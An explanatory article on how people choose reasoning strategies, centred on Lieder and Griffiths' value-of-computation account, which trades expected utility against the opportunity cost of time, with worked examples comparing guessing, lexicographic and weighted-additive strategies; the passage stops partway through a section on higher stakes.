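# Choosing how to think when time is costly: strategy selection as a trade-off between expected utility and reasoning time

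## What is the problem of choosing how to think?

In the psychology of judgment and decision-making, strategy selection is the process by which a person chooses how to work out an answer. Most problems can be approached in several ways. A shopper can compare two phones on price alone or on every specification, and a child can add 4 and 3 by counting on fingers or by remembering the sum. A strategy is a complete procedure that takes a problem and returns an answer or a choice. The strategies available to a person are their toolbox, and the quick ones, which ignore some of the information, are called heuristics. Since the 1970s, researchers have asked what determines which strategy people use, and whether they use a good one.

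In *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2017) proposed that people pick the strategy with the best balance between its expected reward and the time it should take, and that they learn from experience to predict both. Comparing several strategies on the same problem helps show why such a theory is needed.

### One choice, several ways of making it

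Suppose someone will draw one ball from an urn and must first pick one of three gambles. Of every hundred balls, 40 are red, 30 blue, 20 green and 10 yellow. The gambles pay these amounts in dollars:

| Gamble | Red (40%) | Blue (30%) | Green (20%) | Yellow (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The person could simply guess. That takes no reading at all, and over many such guesses it would bring about $5.13 a time.

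A second possibility is the lexicographic heuristic (LEX), in which the person compares the options' payoffs only on the most probable outcome where they differ. Red is the most probable colour and A pays the most on red, so the person takes A. The person would have considered blue only if the gambles had tied on red.

The weighted-additive strategy (WADD) uses everything in the table. The person multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the results for each gamble. For A, the total is 0.4 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = $5.50. The total for B is $6.20 and for C $3.70, so the person chooses B. This requires reading twelve payoffs and doing twelve multiplications and nine additions, whereas LEX only requires looking at one column.

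Elimination-by-aspects (EBA), which Amos Tversky described in 1972, lies somewhere in between. The person sets a cutoff, say $5, and eliminates every gamble that pays less than this on the most probable outcome, which rules out C. They then apply the cutoff to the next most probable outcome, blue, which rules out A and leaves B. If several gambles had survived every colour, the person would have picked among them at random. The choice depends a good deal on the cutoff. At $7, B and C are both eliminated in the first round, leaving A.

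The WADD totals are expected values, in dollars. Decision theorists usually replace the dollars with utilities, numbers for how much each outcome is worth to the person. The probability-weighted sum of these utilities is the option's expected utility, and the classical standard of rational choice is to take the option with the highest expected utility. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) measured the accuracy of strategies for risky choice against the WADD total, so WADD is correct by definition whenever a person has time to finish it.

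People also make inferences from clues, such as which of two companies is more likely to repay a loan. Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed take-the-best (TTB) for these problems in 1996. *The importance of learning when making inferences* (Rieskamp, 2008) explains that a person using TTB looks first at the most valid clue, the one that most reliably points to the right answer, and moves on to the second only if the first does not separate the options. The version of WADD for these problems weights each clue by its validity and adds up the results. TTB and LEX are so similar that Lieder and Griffiths have used both names for the heuristic in risky choice.

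How much a person loses by ignoring the weaker information depends on the problem. In the urn above, B's better payoffs on blue, green and yellow make up for its worse payoff on red, so the problem is compensatory. If the urn instead held 85 red balls, 10 blue, 4 green and 1 yellow, with the same payoffs, A would be worth $8.13 and B $6.09. Even if B paid $10 on every colour except red, it would be worth only $6.60. Lieder and Griffiths, in *When to use which heuristic* (2015), call environments noncompensatory when the weights fall off so steeply that the weaker attributes cannot outweigh the strongest one. A person who uses LEX or TTB in such an environment loses nothing by ignoring the weaker attributes.

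### What speed costs in accuracy

Outside such favourable cases, a faster answer tends to be a worse one. This is the speed–accuracy trade-off, and Payne and colleagues measured it by computer simulation. They broke ten strategies down into elementary operations, small mental steps such as reading a number or comparing two of them, and counted the steps each strategy took. They ran every strategy on 200 random problems in each of 288 conditions, and scored accuracy on a scale where random choice gets 0 and WADD gets 1. (On the first urn, LEX would score about a third.)

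In some environments, a simpler strategy saved a lot of effort and lost surprisingly little accuracy. Where some weights were much larger than others, LEX reached about 90% of WADD's accuracy with about 40% of the operations. EBA's accuracy averaged 0.65 across all environments, and it used 85 operations compared with WADD's 160. Adding up payoffs without weighting them scored 89% with about half the effort, but only in an environment where the weights were fairly even and some options were worse than others in every respect. No heuristic did well in every environment, so a person who wanted to be both accurate and quick would have to keep switching strategies.

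Deadlines made switching even more important. Payne and colleagues also stopped the strategies after 50 operations and took whatever answer was available. In one environment, WADD's accuracy fell from 1.0 to about 0.2, while EBA's fell only from 0.69 to 0.56 on average. WADD was therefore more accurate only when there was time to finish it. Someone who runs out of time using WADD has studied some options thoroughly and others not at all, whereas someone using EBA has at least looked at every option once.

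These figures rest on the assumption that all elementary operations take equally long, which Payne and colleagues called an oversimplification. The figures also show only what a person could achieve with each strategy, not whether people switch strategies as they should.

### From weighing costs to learning from success

Bounded rationality is the idea that people have to decide within limits of time, knowledge and mental capacity. It goes back to Herbert Simon, who argued from 1955 onward that the exhaustive weighing in economists' models of choice did not fit what was known about human thinking. Simon's own example of a strategy that respects these limits was satisficing, which means considering the options one at a time and taking the first that clears a cutoff on every attribute. Bounded rationality gives a reason for using shortcuts but doesn't predict which one a person will use on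 a given problem.

Beach and Mitchell (1978), in *A Contingency Model for the Selection of Decision Strategies*, addressed that question by supposing that people want the strategy that requires the least investment for a satisfactory solution, so their choice varies with the problem, the surroundings and the person. Christensen-Szalanski and Beach (1977) had already worked out the mechanism in a technical report, *A Mechanism for Decision Strategy Selection and Some Implications*. They gave each strategy a subjective probability P of leading to the correct decision. If a correct decision is worth U<sub>c</sub> and an incorrect one U<sub>i</sub>, the expected benefit of the strategy is P·U<sub>c</sub> + (1 − P)·U<sub>i</sub>. The person subtracts from this the value of the time, effort and sometimes money the strategy requires, and uses the strategy with the largest remainder.

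Under this rule, the value of a better strategy depends on the difference between the payoffs for being right and being wrong. Christensen-Szalanski and Beach illustrated this by comparing a $1,000 commission for a correct decision with a $500 salary plus a $500 commission. Both plans pay $1,000 for a correct decision, but the second also pays $500 for a wrong one. Raising the chance of being right from 70% to 80% is therefore worth $100 under the first plan and $50 under the second. If the better strategy takes $70 worth of effort, it is worth using only under the first plan. In this model, a deadline just removes the strategies that take too long. Christensen-Szalanski and Beach thought that people roughly weigh payoffs against effort and time, without consciously doing these calculations.

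Payne, Bettman and Johnson turned this outline into a research programme. They measured effort by counting elementary operations, which gave cost–benefit accounts a measure they had lacked. In an experiment published in 1988, they found that people shifted towards heuristics in the conditions where the simulations favoured them. Their 1993 book, *The Adaptive Decision Maker*, presents strategy choice as a balance between effort and accuracy.

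Many researchers gave up on the idea that people select strategies by weighing each one's benefits against the time and effort it takes. The most damaging objection is that fully analyzing every available strategy would usually take longer than just running the most accurate one. The person would also need a strategy for doing the analysis, which threatens a regress. Rieskamp adds that money, accuracy, effort and time all have to be measured on a single scale, and that proponents of the approach had never spelled out how a mind would do this.

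There is also some behavioural evidence from an experiment published in 2003, in which Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks asked 24 people to pick the more profitable of two shares. Each of six clues cost a penny, and a correct answer earned 7 pence. Anyone who bought all six clues could clear at most 1 penny, while guessing would earn 3.5 pence on average, so people who weighed costs and benefits should have bought few clues from the start. But when Rieskamp reanalysed the data with a learning model, 14 of the 24 appeared to lean towards WADD at the start, and the group moved towards TTB as the trials went on. This is suggestive, but I would not call it decisive. Participants got feedback from the first trial, so their starting preferences had to be inferred from the fitted model. A person can also use a version of WADD that stops buying clues once the remaining ones could no longer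 change the answer, so leaning towards WADD is a less wasteful mistake than it first appears.

The alternative was to let success do the selecting. Three models of this kind recur throughout the literature.

The first is strategy selection learning (SSL), from Rieskamp and Otto's *SSL* (2006). It assumes that a person has an expectancy for each strategy, which is the sum of an initial leaning and all the payoffs the strategy has brought so far. The probability of using a strategy is proportional to its expectancy, so a strategy that keeps producing good payoffs gradually replaces the others.

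Erev and Barron proposed RELACS (reinforcement learning among cognitive strategies) in *On Adaptation, Maximization, and Reinforcement Learning Among Cognitive Strategies* (2005) to explain why people who make the same choice hundreds of times still fail to settle on the better option. They assume that people have three strategies for such repeated choices and favour whichever has produced the best payoffs, with recent payoffs counting for more than old ones. It is not clear that this learning helps explain people's choices. Lebiere, Gonzalez and Martin point out in *Instance-Based Decision Making Model of Repeated Binary Choice* (2007) that, by Erev and Barron's own analysis, picking among the three strategies at random fitted the data just as well.

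*SCADS* (Shrager and Siegler, 1998) models how young children add. In the model, a child associates strategies with types of problem, and each use of a strategy strengthens the association, most when the answer is right. The child then picks the strategy with the highest product of two strengths, one for this type of problem and one for problems in general.

All three models avoid the lengthy analysis, but they are less flexible as a result. SSL and RELACS ignore the features of the problem, so someone who meets the two urns in random order, day after day, can learn only which strategy works better on average, and will tend to use it even on the urn where it works worse. A child in SCADS could treat the urns differently, but only if they had already been sorted into types. Lieder and Griffiths see this as the main failing of the earlier models. They note that their own theory is not unique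 in accounting for thinking time, because the rewards in the older models can include a penalty for it too.

### Rational metareasoning and its neighbours

Lieder and Griffiths went back to weighing costs against benefits, but in a form that a mind might be able to use. They took this approach from artificial intelligence, where Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald had set out the principles of rational metareasoning in 1991. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, explains that if reasoning is solving a problem, metareasoning is solving the problem of how to solve it. The designer of a chess program faces this second problem when more search might improve the next move but would also run down the clock. Russell and Wefald proposed treating a computation like any other action and carrying it out only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Lieder and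 Griffiths apply the same test to whole strategies, using a quantity called the value of computation. In their model, people estimate this value from a few visible features of the problem rather than working it out afresh each time.

Griffiths argues that the test may matter even more for people than for machines. An engineer can often buy more computing power, but a person has only one brain and a limited lifetime to use it.

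Two other labels are common in this literature, and their meanings overlap. In 2015, Samuel Gershman, Eric Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum used "computational rationality" as a broad name for research on how brains, minds and machines can aim for the highest expected utility while taking into account the resources that computation uses. Richard Lewis, Andrew Howes and Satinder Singh had used the same phrase in 2014 for the more specific method of describing the machinery a mind has to work with, then working out which of the programs that could run on it would do best. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths prefer "resource rationality", and call a strategy resource-rational if it makes optimal use of finite cognitive resources.

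These labels differ in emphasis, but that matters less than how they all differ from Simon's view. A satisficer stops at an option that is good enough, and nobody has to show that stopping there was optimal. Computational and resource rationality set a stricter standard, which a person meets only by doing as well as anyone could within the limits.

That standard changes an old argument about heuristics. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman traced systematic errors of judgment to heuristics, and some later writers have treated heuristics as defects of the human mind. Gigerenzer and colleagues replied with cases where simple heuristics do very well because they suit the environment. Lieder and Griffiths observe that the two camps have been pointing at different situations. A person who uses LEX gives up 70 cents in expected value on the first urn and nothing on the second. Even on the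 first urn, LEX is the better choice if WADD takes a minute longer and the person's minute is worth more than 70 cents.

This argument needs an independent way to measure the value of time, because researchers who can set that value however they like can justify almost any hasty decision as saving time. Lieder and Griffiths think that, given such a measure, most heuristics are neither rational nor irrational in themselves, and that researchers still need to find out whether people choose them well.

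## How does the account score a reasoning strategy?

Lieder and Griffiths score each strategy by its value of computation (VOC), which is its expected utility minus the cost of the time it takes:

VOC(s, problem) = E[U | s, problem] − γ · E[T | s, problem]

Here s is a strategy, such as LEX or WADD. U is the utility of the outcome the person gets by acting on the strategy's answer. T is the strategy's execution time on this problem. γ is the opportunity cost of time, the reward a person forgoes for each unit of time spent thinking. Multiplying T by γ converts time into units of utility, so it can be subtracted from U.

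E[…] is the expected value over everything that could turn out differently when the person uses strategy s on this problem. The payoff depends partly on luck, and the time can also vary. For example, a person using LEX finishes sooner if the first outcome they look at separates the options.

### Where the formula comes from

The formula is a special case of a broader definition, which leaves open what thinking costs:

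VOC(s, problem) = E[U(s(problem); problem) − cost(s, problem)]

The term s(problem) is the action that the strategy selects. For LEX on the first urn, it is "take gamble A". Lieder and Griffiths then assume that the cost comes mainly from the time the strategy takes, and that every second costs the same:

cost(s, problem) = γ · T(s, problem)

Putting this cost into the broader definition gives the formula at the top, because γ is a constant and the expected value of a difference equals the difference of the expected values.

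With a constant γ, the score drops by the same amount for the twentieth second of thought as for the first. Deadlines don't fit that pattern, so Lieder and Griffiths represent them in U instead. In their simulations, as in those of Payne and colleagues, a strategy that ran out of time returned its best guess so far, so the deadline lowered the strategy's expected utility without changing γ.

### Three strategies on one problem

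Suppose a person can answer a problem by guessing, by LEX or by WADD, and that a second of their time is worth 0.1 points. The numbers are invented:

| Strategy | Expected utility (points) | Expected time (seconds) | Cost of time at γ = 0.1 | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 1 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| LEX | 6.2 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| WADD | 7.0 | 20 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

WADD gives the best answers, but LEX has the highest VOC. Moving from guessing to LEX adds 1.2 points and takes time worth 0.4 points, so VOC rises. Moving from LEX to WADD adds another 0.8 points, but the extra 15 seconds are worth 1.5 points, so VOC falls. The ranking depends on γ, which depends on what else the person could do with the time.

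### Choosing a strategy for every problem

A person facing a new problem can't see the figures in that table. What they can see are features of the problem, such as the number of options, the spread of the probabilities or the range of the payoffs. Lieder and Griffiths therefore define the selection problem as finding the best mapping m from features to strategies, a rule of the form "when problems look like this, use that strategy":

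argmax<sub>m</sub> Σ P<sub>E</sub>(problem) · VOC(m(f(problem)), problem)

The sum runs over all the problems that could come up in an environment E. P<sub>E</sub>(problem) is how often each one comes up, f(problem) is the list of its visible features, and m(f(problem)) is the strategy that the mapping assigns to those features. "Argmax" means the mapping that makes the sum as large as possible, so the best mapping is the one with the highest average VOC.

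To see what the mapping adds, suppose the table describes problems where one outcome is much more likely than the others, and half of the person's problems are like this. In the other half, the probabilities are nearly even, and LEX earns 6.0 points and WADD 8.0, in the same times as before. On these problems, LEX scores 5.5 and WADD 6.0. Across all the problems, always using LEX averages 5.6 and always using WADD averages 5.5. A person who looks at the probabilities first, and uses WADD only when they are nearly even, averages 5.85. A person who couldn't tell the two sorts of problem apart would do best to always use LEX.

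How people could learn such a mapping from experience is a separate question. The definition only fixes what they would be trying to learn.

### Measuring how long a strategy takes

The most direct way to find T is to time people. Lieder and Griffiths did this for two ways of sorting a list of numbers. One hundred people used cocktail sort, sweeping back and forth through the list and swapping neighbours that were out of order. Another hundred used merge sort, combining short sorted lists into longer ones. The computer accepted only the correct next move. The average times in seconds came out as:

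- cocktail sort: 19.59 + 0.19 × comparisons + 0.31 × moves
- merge sort: 13.98 + 1.10 × comparisons + 0.52 × moves

A comparison took almost six times as long in merge sort as in cocktail sort, a difference that counting comparisons would not have revealed. But this way of measuring time works only when researchers can observe and enforce each step. It also assumes that people following instructions take about as long as people who choose the strategy themselves.

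People carry out most decision strategies in their heads, so researchers usually estimate the reasoning time T by counting elementary operations. For risky choice, Lieder and Griffiths counted the operations each strategy needed and assumed each operation takes one second. For children's addition, they allowed half a second per counting step, a figure based on earlier research. They also assumed each step had a 4% chance of going wrong, so longer strategies took more time and were more prone to error.

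Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988) checked such counts against people's actual times in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*. Their participants chose among job candidates rated on several attributes, each with an importance weight. With four candidates and three attributes, a person using WADD reads a weight and a rating for every attribute of every candidate, which makes 24 reads. The person also does 12 multiplications, 8 additions and 3 comparisons of a new total with the best so far. That makes 47 operations, which take 47 seconds if each takes one second.

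Bettman and colleagues trained seven adults in six strategies and had them make 20 choices with each. The information was hidden in on-screen cells that opened only in the order the strategy required. WADD took 47.8 seconds on average for problems of this size, so the one-second assumption was very accurate. It was inaccurate for problems with six candidates and three attributes, where WADD requires 71 operations but took 162 seconds on average. That average is noisy because it comes from seven people who each solved only one or two such problems.

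Across all the problems, a simple count of operations explained 75% of the variation in response times. Counting only the reads did equally well. The fit rose to 84% when Bettman and colleagues let each kind of operation have its own duration: about 1.2 seconds for a read, 0.8 for an addition and 2.2 for a multiplication. Treating all operations as equal therefore underestimates how long WADD takes, because it uses so many multiplications.

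Letting the durations differ between strategies did not improve the fit significantly. One set of durations may therefore be enough for every strategy, although the sorting times show that this can't be assumed. The durations did differ between people. When participants were later free to choose their own strategy, the three who were relatively slow at arithmetic searched the information more selectively, as people using heuristics do. Seven people are too few to settle the matter, but the VOC formula predicts this pattern. If WADD takes one person 20 seconds and another 40, its VOC is lower for the slower person even when both value their time equally.

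Counting also assumes that people perform one operation at a time and spend no time working out what to do next. Fechner, Schooler and Pachur, in *Cognitive Costs of Decision Making Strategies*, relaxed the first assumption by simulating strategies in ACT-R, a computer model of basic mental processes, some of which can run in parallel. They then calculated how much of each strategy's total time was due to each mental resource.

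Another option is to penalize the number of operations instead of the time they take. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) scores a planning strategy by its expected reward minus λ · N, where N is the number of planning operations and λ is the penalty for each. If every operation takes equally long, this is equivalent to penalizing time, with λ equal to γ times the duration of one operation.

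### Is time the only cost?

Two mental tasks can take equally long even though one is much more effortful, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman pointed out in 1973. For example, most people would rather spend twenty seconds copying figures than twenty seconds adding them up in their heads. Bettman and colleagues found some support for Kahneman's point when they asked participants to rate the effort of each choice, because the ratings correlated only 0.29 with the time taken. However, people may not be good at reporting their own effort, which could partly explain the low correlation.

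Better evidence comes from how much money people will give up to avoid effort. In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) used the N-back task, in which people watch a series of letters and report whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. A higher N requires people to keep more letters in mind but doesn't make the series last longer. After practising, participants chose between repeating a harder level for $2 and repeating the 1-back for less. The researchers adjusted the smaller amount until a participant valued the two offers equally.

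The young adults would on average give up $1.02 of the $2 to do the 1-back instead of the 4-back, and the older adults would give up $1.60. If time were the only thing people weighed against the reward, they should have wanted no extra money for the harder levels. Their pay did not depend on how well they did, so they were not simply avoiding failure. The effect of load also remained when Westbrook and colleagues controlled for accuracy and response time. The young adults even responded faster on the 6-back than on the 2-back, yet the value they put on a level kept falling as N rose.

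People will also lose time to save effort. In one experiment in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010), participants could win a game by either filling a board with pieces or clearing it. One key added pieces and another removed them, but which key did which depended on the colour of the pieces, so switching from filling to clearing meant reversing the rule they had been following. Sometimes the board changed suddenly, so that a person who had been filling it found it nearly empty and could finish sooner by clearing it.

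After these changes, participants stuck with the slower goal 43% of the time. At the start of a game, when they had no rule to reverse, they picked the slower goal 34% of the time. Kool and colleagues excluded boards where the delay from switching might have made carrying on quicker. The gap of nine percentage points is modest, and they note that it could be due to priming, where a person keeps pressing the same key for the same colour out of habit. Still, if participants stuck with the slower goal to avoid effort, they broke the time-only rule because it doesn't take effort into account.

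Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that some strategies are more effortful than others and that their cost term does not capture this. They suggest working out how much of each mental resource, such as working memory, a strategy uses at each moment, and adding up the opportunity costs of those resources until the strategy finishes. In *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021) adopted a definition of this kind, which covers all the cognitive resources a strategy uses or blocks. Including blocked resources matters because a person holding a subtotal in mind can't use that part of their memory for anything else, even while doing nothing with the subtotal.

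Suppose a person can carry out WADD on paper or in their head, and both ways take 20 seconds and earn 7.0 points. The time-only formula gives both a score of 5.0. If doing it in their head requires keeping four numbers in memory throughout, and each number lowers the score by 0.01 points per second, the score falls by another 0.8 points to 4.2. The extension reduces to the original formula when every strategy uses the same resources at the same rate, because then only time differs.

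Effort could also count against a strategy, separately from time. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) compares the cost terms in several models of thinking, including a model of cognitive control with separate terms for effort and time. A separate effort term may be hard to distinguish from an opportunity cost of memory. *A Timeline of Cognitive Costs in Decision Making* (Schulze, Aka and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two ideas are closely linked, because using a scarce resource on one task keeps it from others, and the unpleasant feeling of effort may make people use it carefully.

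### What counts as breaking the rule

The VOC formula is normative, meaning that it describes how people ought to choose strategies, whether or not they do. As Griffiths points out, the classical standard of expected utility applies only to the action, regardless of how the person arrived at it. The VOC rule also counts the time spent reasoning. In the example with three strategies, the classical standard favours the action WADD recommends, even though a person who uses WADD to find it ends up 0.7 points worse off than with LEX.

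A person breaks the rule by using one strategy when another in their toolbox has a higher VOC, given the features they can see. In the example, using WADD breaks the rule, and so does guessing, which loses 0.8 points. A bad outcome is not in itself a violation, because a heuristic that is worth using on average will sometimes pick the wrong option. A person also doesn't break the rule by passing over a strategy they can't carry out. Skirzyński and colleagues explicitly compare only strategies the person can execute.

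If the rule also counts effort, violations are harder to detect. When someone avoids WADD despite having plenty of time, a researcher can always suppose that they find it very tiring. To test the extended rule, researchers would have to measure separately how much weight people give to effort, perhaps with offers like those of Westbrook and colleagues, and then see whether that weight predicts which strategies people use. They would probably need to measure it for each person, since some participants in that study always took the easier task and others always took the harder one.

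The formula also leaves out the time it takes to choose a strategy, which Schulze and colleagues think researchers have largely overlooked. Lieder and Griffiths estimate that the brain could choose in a fraction of a second, but they add that nobody has proved their selection mechanism to be the best possible for a mind with limited computing power. In the example, spending half a second on selection would lower the score by 0.05 points, which hardly matters. Spending eight seconds would lower it by 0.8 points, and the person would have done just as well by guessing immediately.

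## What sets the cost of time, and how does it move choices between speed and accuracy?

In the example with three strategies, LEX had the highest VOC because γ, the value of a second of the person's time, was 0.1 points. WADD would have had the highest VOC if γ had been lower, and guessing would have if γ had been much higher.

### Where one strategy overtakes another

WADD earns more than LEX but takes longer. Their VOCs are equal when

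U<sub>WADD</sub> − γ · T<sub>WADD</sub> = U<sub>LEX</sub> − γ · T<sub>LEX</sub>

Solving for γ gives the switching point:

γ* = (U<sub>WADD</sub> − U<sub>LEX</sub>) / (T<sub>WADD</sub> − T<sub>LEX</sub>)

WADD earns 7.0 points in 20 seconds and LEX earns 6.2 in 5, so each extra second of WADD earns 0.8 / 15, or about 0.053 points. The two strategies are equally good when the value of a second, γ, equals this threshold, γ*. Guessing earns 5.0 points in 1 second, so the threshold between LEX and guessing is 1.2 / 4 = 0.30. WADD is therefore best when γ is below 0.053, LEX when it is between 0.053 and 0.30, and guessing when it is higher.

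Now suppose the person knows a fourth strategy, which earns 6.3 points in 15 seconds. These are the VOCs of all four at three values of γ:

| Strategy | γ = 0.02 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 4.98 | 4.9 | **4.5** |
| LEX | 6.1 | **5.7** | 3.7 |
| Fourth strategy | 6.0 | 4.8 | −1.2 |
| WADD | **6.6** | 5.0 | −3.0 |

The fourth strategy is never the best choice at any value of γ, because it beats LEX only if γ is below 0.1 / 10 = 0.01 and beats WADD only if γ is above 0.7 / 5 = 0.14. Anyone willing to spend ten extra seconds for 0.1 points should also be willing to spend five more for another 0.7. To be the best choice at some γ, a 15-second strategy would have to score more than 6.73 points, the value at 15 seconds on a straight line from LEX to WADD.

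One way to test the theory is to see whether people who know all four strategies keep using the fourth on these problems. No cost of time could explain that choice, even though the fourth strategy is more accurate than LEX and faster than WADD.

### Why the cost of time should equal the reward rate

To work out the opportunity cost of time directly, a person would have to consider everything else they could have done with it. In *Deciding How To Decide*, Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015) describe a shortcut, which is to keep a running average of rewards per unit of time. An activity is worth its time if it brings rewards faster than this average.

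The idea came to Lieder and Griffiths partly from research on how fast animals work. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, modelled a rat that chooses both an action, such as pressing a lever for food, and the time τ to take over it. Acting quickly costs the rat energy, which they wrote as C/τ, where C is a constant. Acting slowly costs it τ · R, where R is its average reward per second after subtracting costs, because the rat gives up that much by doing nothing else in the meantime. In the simplest feeding schedules, the best time is

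τ* = √(C / R)

If the average reward is four times as high, the rat should take half as long. This could explain why hungry rats do everything faster, even grooming, which brings no food. Food is worth more to a hungry rat, so it loses more with every second away from the lever.

A person who thinks quickly gives up accuracy instead of energy, but a slow decision delays later rewards in the same way. To see that γ should equal the reward rate, suppose the person solves the same sort of problem over and over, with a fixed delay after each answer before the next problem appears. Their reward rate is U / (T + delay). In points per second, it comes to:

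| Delay | Guessing | LEX | WADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | **0.83** | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 20 seconds | 0.238 | **0.248** | 0.175 |
| 200 seconds | 0.025 | 0.030 | **0.032** |

With a 5-second delay, guessing earns the most, at 0.83 points per second. If γ is set to that rate, guessing also has the highest VOC, as it does whenever γ is above 0.30. With a 20-second delay, LEX earns the most, at 0.248 points per second, and has the highest VOC when γ equals that rate. With a 200-second delay, the same is true of WADD, at 0.032 points per second.

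This is no accident of the numbers. Call the best achievable rate ρ and the delay D. No strategy earns more than ρ, so for every strategy U / (T + D) ≤ ρ, which can be rearranged as

U − ρ · T ≤ ρ · D

The left side is the strategy's VOC when γ = ρ. The right side is the same for every strategy, and only a strategy that earns the best rate reaches it. So the strategy with the best reward rate also has the highest VOC.

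Someone who starts with a poor strategy can still find the best one, even though their reward rate depends on the strategy they already use. Suppose the delay is 5 seconds and they always use WADD, earning 0.28 points per second. At γ = 0.28, LEX has the highest VOC, so they switch to LEX and earn 0.62. At γ = 0.62, guessing has the highest VOC, so they switch again and earn 0.83. At γ = 0.83, guessing still has the highest VOC, so they stop switching.

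Boureau and colleagues note that the average reward rate is exactly the right measure of the cost of time in some settings, such as certain foraging problems, but only an approximation in many others. It doesn't account for investments that pay off later. For example, a manager who judged an hour of training an employee by what it earned that day would never train anyone. Using the average reward rate also means treating a person's time as either wholly occupied or wholly free, so it can't measure the cost of filling half of working memory. Outside the laboratory, the other ways to spend the time include daydreaming and planning lunch, whose rewards are hard to measure.

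### Learning the rate from experience

Nobody tells people their reward rate, so Lieder and Griffiths assume that they estimate it. In the model, a person starts with a guess of 1 point per second and gives it as much weight as 60 seconds of experience. They then combine it with what they have earned so far by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The guess and the evidence are both represented by bell curves, so the updated estimate is an average of the two, weighted by time:

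estimated γ = (1 + total reward / 60) / (1 + total seconds / 60)

Multiplying the top and bottom by 60 gives a simpler form:

estimated γ = (60 + total reward) / (60 + total seconds)

It is as if the person had already spent a minute on the task and earned 60 points.

Suppose someone starts the problems with the 20-second delay, already knowing how much each strategy earns and how long it takes. Their initial estimate of 1 point per second is well above the switching point of 0.30, so they guess. The first problem brings 5 points in 21 seconds, including the delay, and the estimate falls to 65 / 81 = 0.80. They keep guessing, and the estimate keeps falling. After 33 problems they have earned 165 points in 693 seconds, and the estimate is 225 / 753 = 0.299. This is just below the switching point, so they change to LEX and stay with it.

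Boureau and colleagues point out that a preference can reverse in this way when a person's estimate of the cost changes, even if the true cost stays the same. In this example, the person uses the wrong strategy for more than eleven minutes because their initial estimate was wrong, but loses only about 7 points, since guessing earns nearly as much as LEX when the delay is 20 seconds.

Under this formula, every second of experience counts equally, however long ago it was. A person who has been at a task for an hour will therefore be slow to notice that it has started to pay less. Otto and Daw (2019), in *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, used a running average that gradually forgets:

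new estimate = (1 − α)<sup>τ</sup> · old estimate + [1 − (1 − α)<sup>τ</sup>] · (reward / τ)

Here τ is the number of seconds since the last update, and α sets how fast old experience fades. Fitting α to response times from a task where participants judged which of two squares held more dots gave a value of 0.0031. At that value, experience loses half its weight in a little under four minutes.

The two formulas can give very different values of γ when conditions change. Suppose a person earns 1 point per second for 20 minutes and then 0.1 points per second for 5 minutes. Lieder and Griffiths's formula gives a γ of 0.83, while Otto and Daw's gives about 0.45. Both values are well above the current rate of 0.1, so the person would keep hurrying for some time after hurrying had stopped being worthwhile.

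It is less clear how the brain might keep such an average. Niv and colleagues suggested that the background level of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, signals this average. However, *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* reports that altering dopamine in healthy people changed how much effort a reward was worth to them but did not change the effect of opportunity cost. The argument for setting γ to the reward rate does not depend on which signal carries the estimate.

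### Deadlines and the cost of a second

"Time pressure" can mean a deadline or a cost per second, but the two affect the VOC differently. A deadline lowers the VOC only of strategies that can't finish in time. WADD needs 20 seconds, so a 30-second deadline changes nothing. Suppose instead that the person has 10 seconds, and that WADD, stopped halfway, earns 5.5 points. LEX still earns 6.2, so it is the better choice even for someone whose time is worth nothing. A cost per second lowers WADD's VOC whether or not the person has time to finish.

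A deadline also gives no reason to finish early. A person with 10 seconds might know a strategy that earns 6.25 points in 9 seconds, which is 0.05 points more than LEX earns but takes 4 seconds longer. If their spare time is worthless, they should use that strategy. If each second is worth 0.1 points (γ = 0.1), they should use LEX instead, because the 4 seconds it saves are worth 0.4 points.

A time limit on a whole session creates an opportunity cost, even though no single problem has a deadline. If someone has four minutes to solve as many problems as they like, each second spent on one problem is a second lost from the others. Lieder and Griffiths used sessions like this in some of their experiments. In *When time is money*, John Payne and colleagues also studied pressure that comes from the cost of delay, and in their computer simulations, LEX was very attractive under it. This fits the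 switching points, since LEX gets most of its benefit in the first few seconds.

### Why not maximise reward divided by time?

Picking the strategy with the highest ratio of reward to time on each problem does not always maximize the reward earned per second overall. In the example, guessing earns 5 points per second of thought, LEX 1.24 and WADD 0.35, so a person following this rule would always guess. With a 200-second delay between problems, they would earn 22% less than with WADD. The ratio leaves out the time between problems and the time spent on any others, both of which count toward the overall reward rate. Maximizing the ratio and maximizing the reward rate are sure to lead to the same choice only when the person faces the same problem repeatedly with no delay.

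Maximising the ratio leads to even stranger choices about losses. If every option loses 10 points, deciding in 1 second scores −10 points per second and deciding in 100 seconds scores −0.1. A person who maximised the ratio would therefore think for as long as possible, even though thinking could not reduce the loss. A person who followed the VOC rule would decide quickly whenever time has any value.

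Lieder and Griffiths tested the ratio by using it in their model instead of the VOC. The model then no longer matched how people chose between methods of sorting a list. But it could still reproduce how Payne and colleagues' participants switched strategies in risky choice, so that experiment doesn't distinguish between the two rules.

### Higher stakes

Suppose every payoff on a problem is multiplied by k. The VOC of a strategy becomes

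k · U − γ · T = k · [U − (γ / k) · T]

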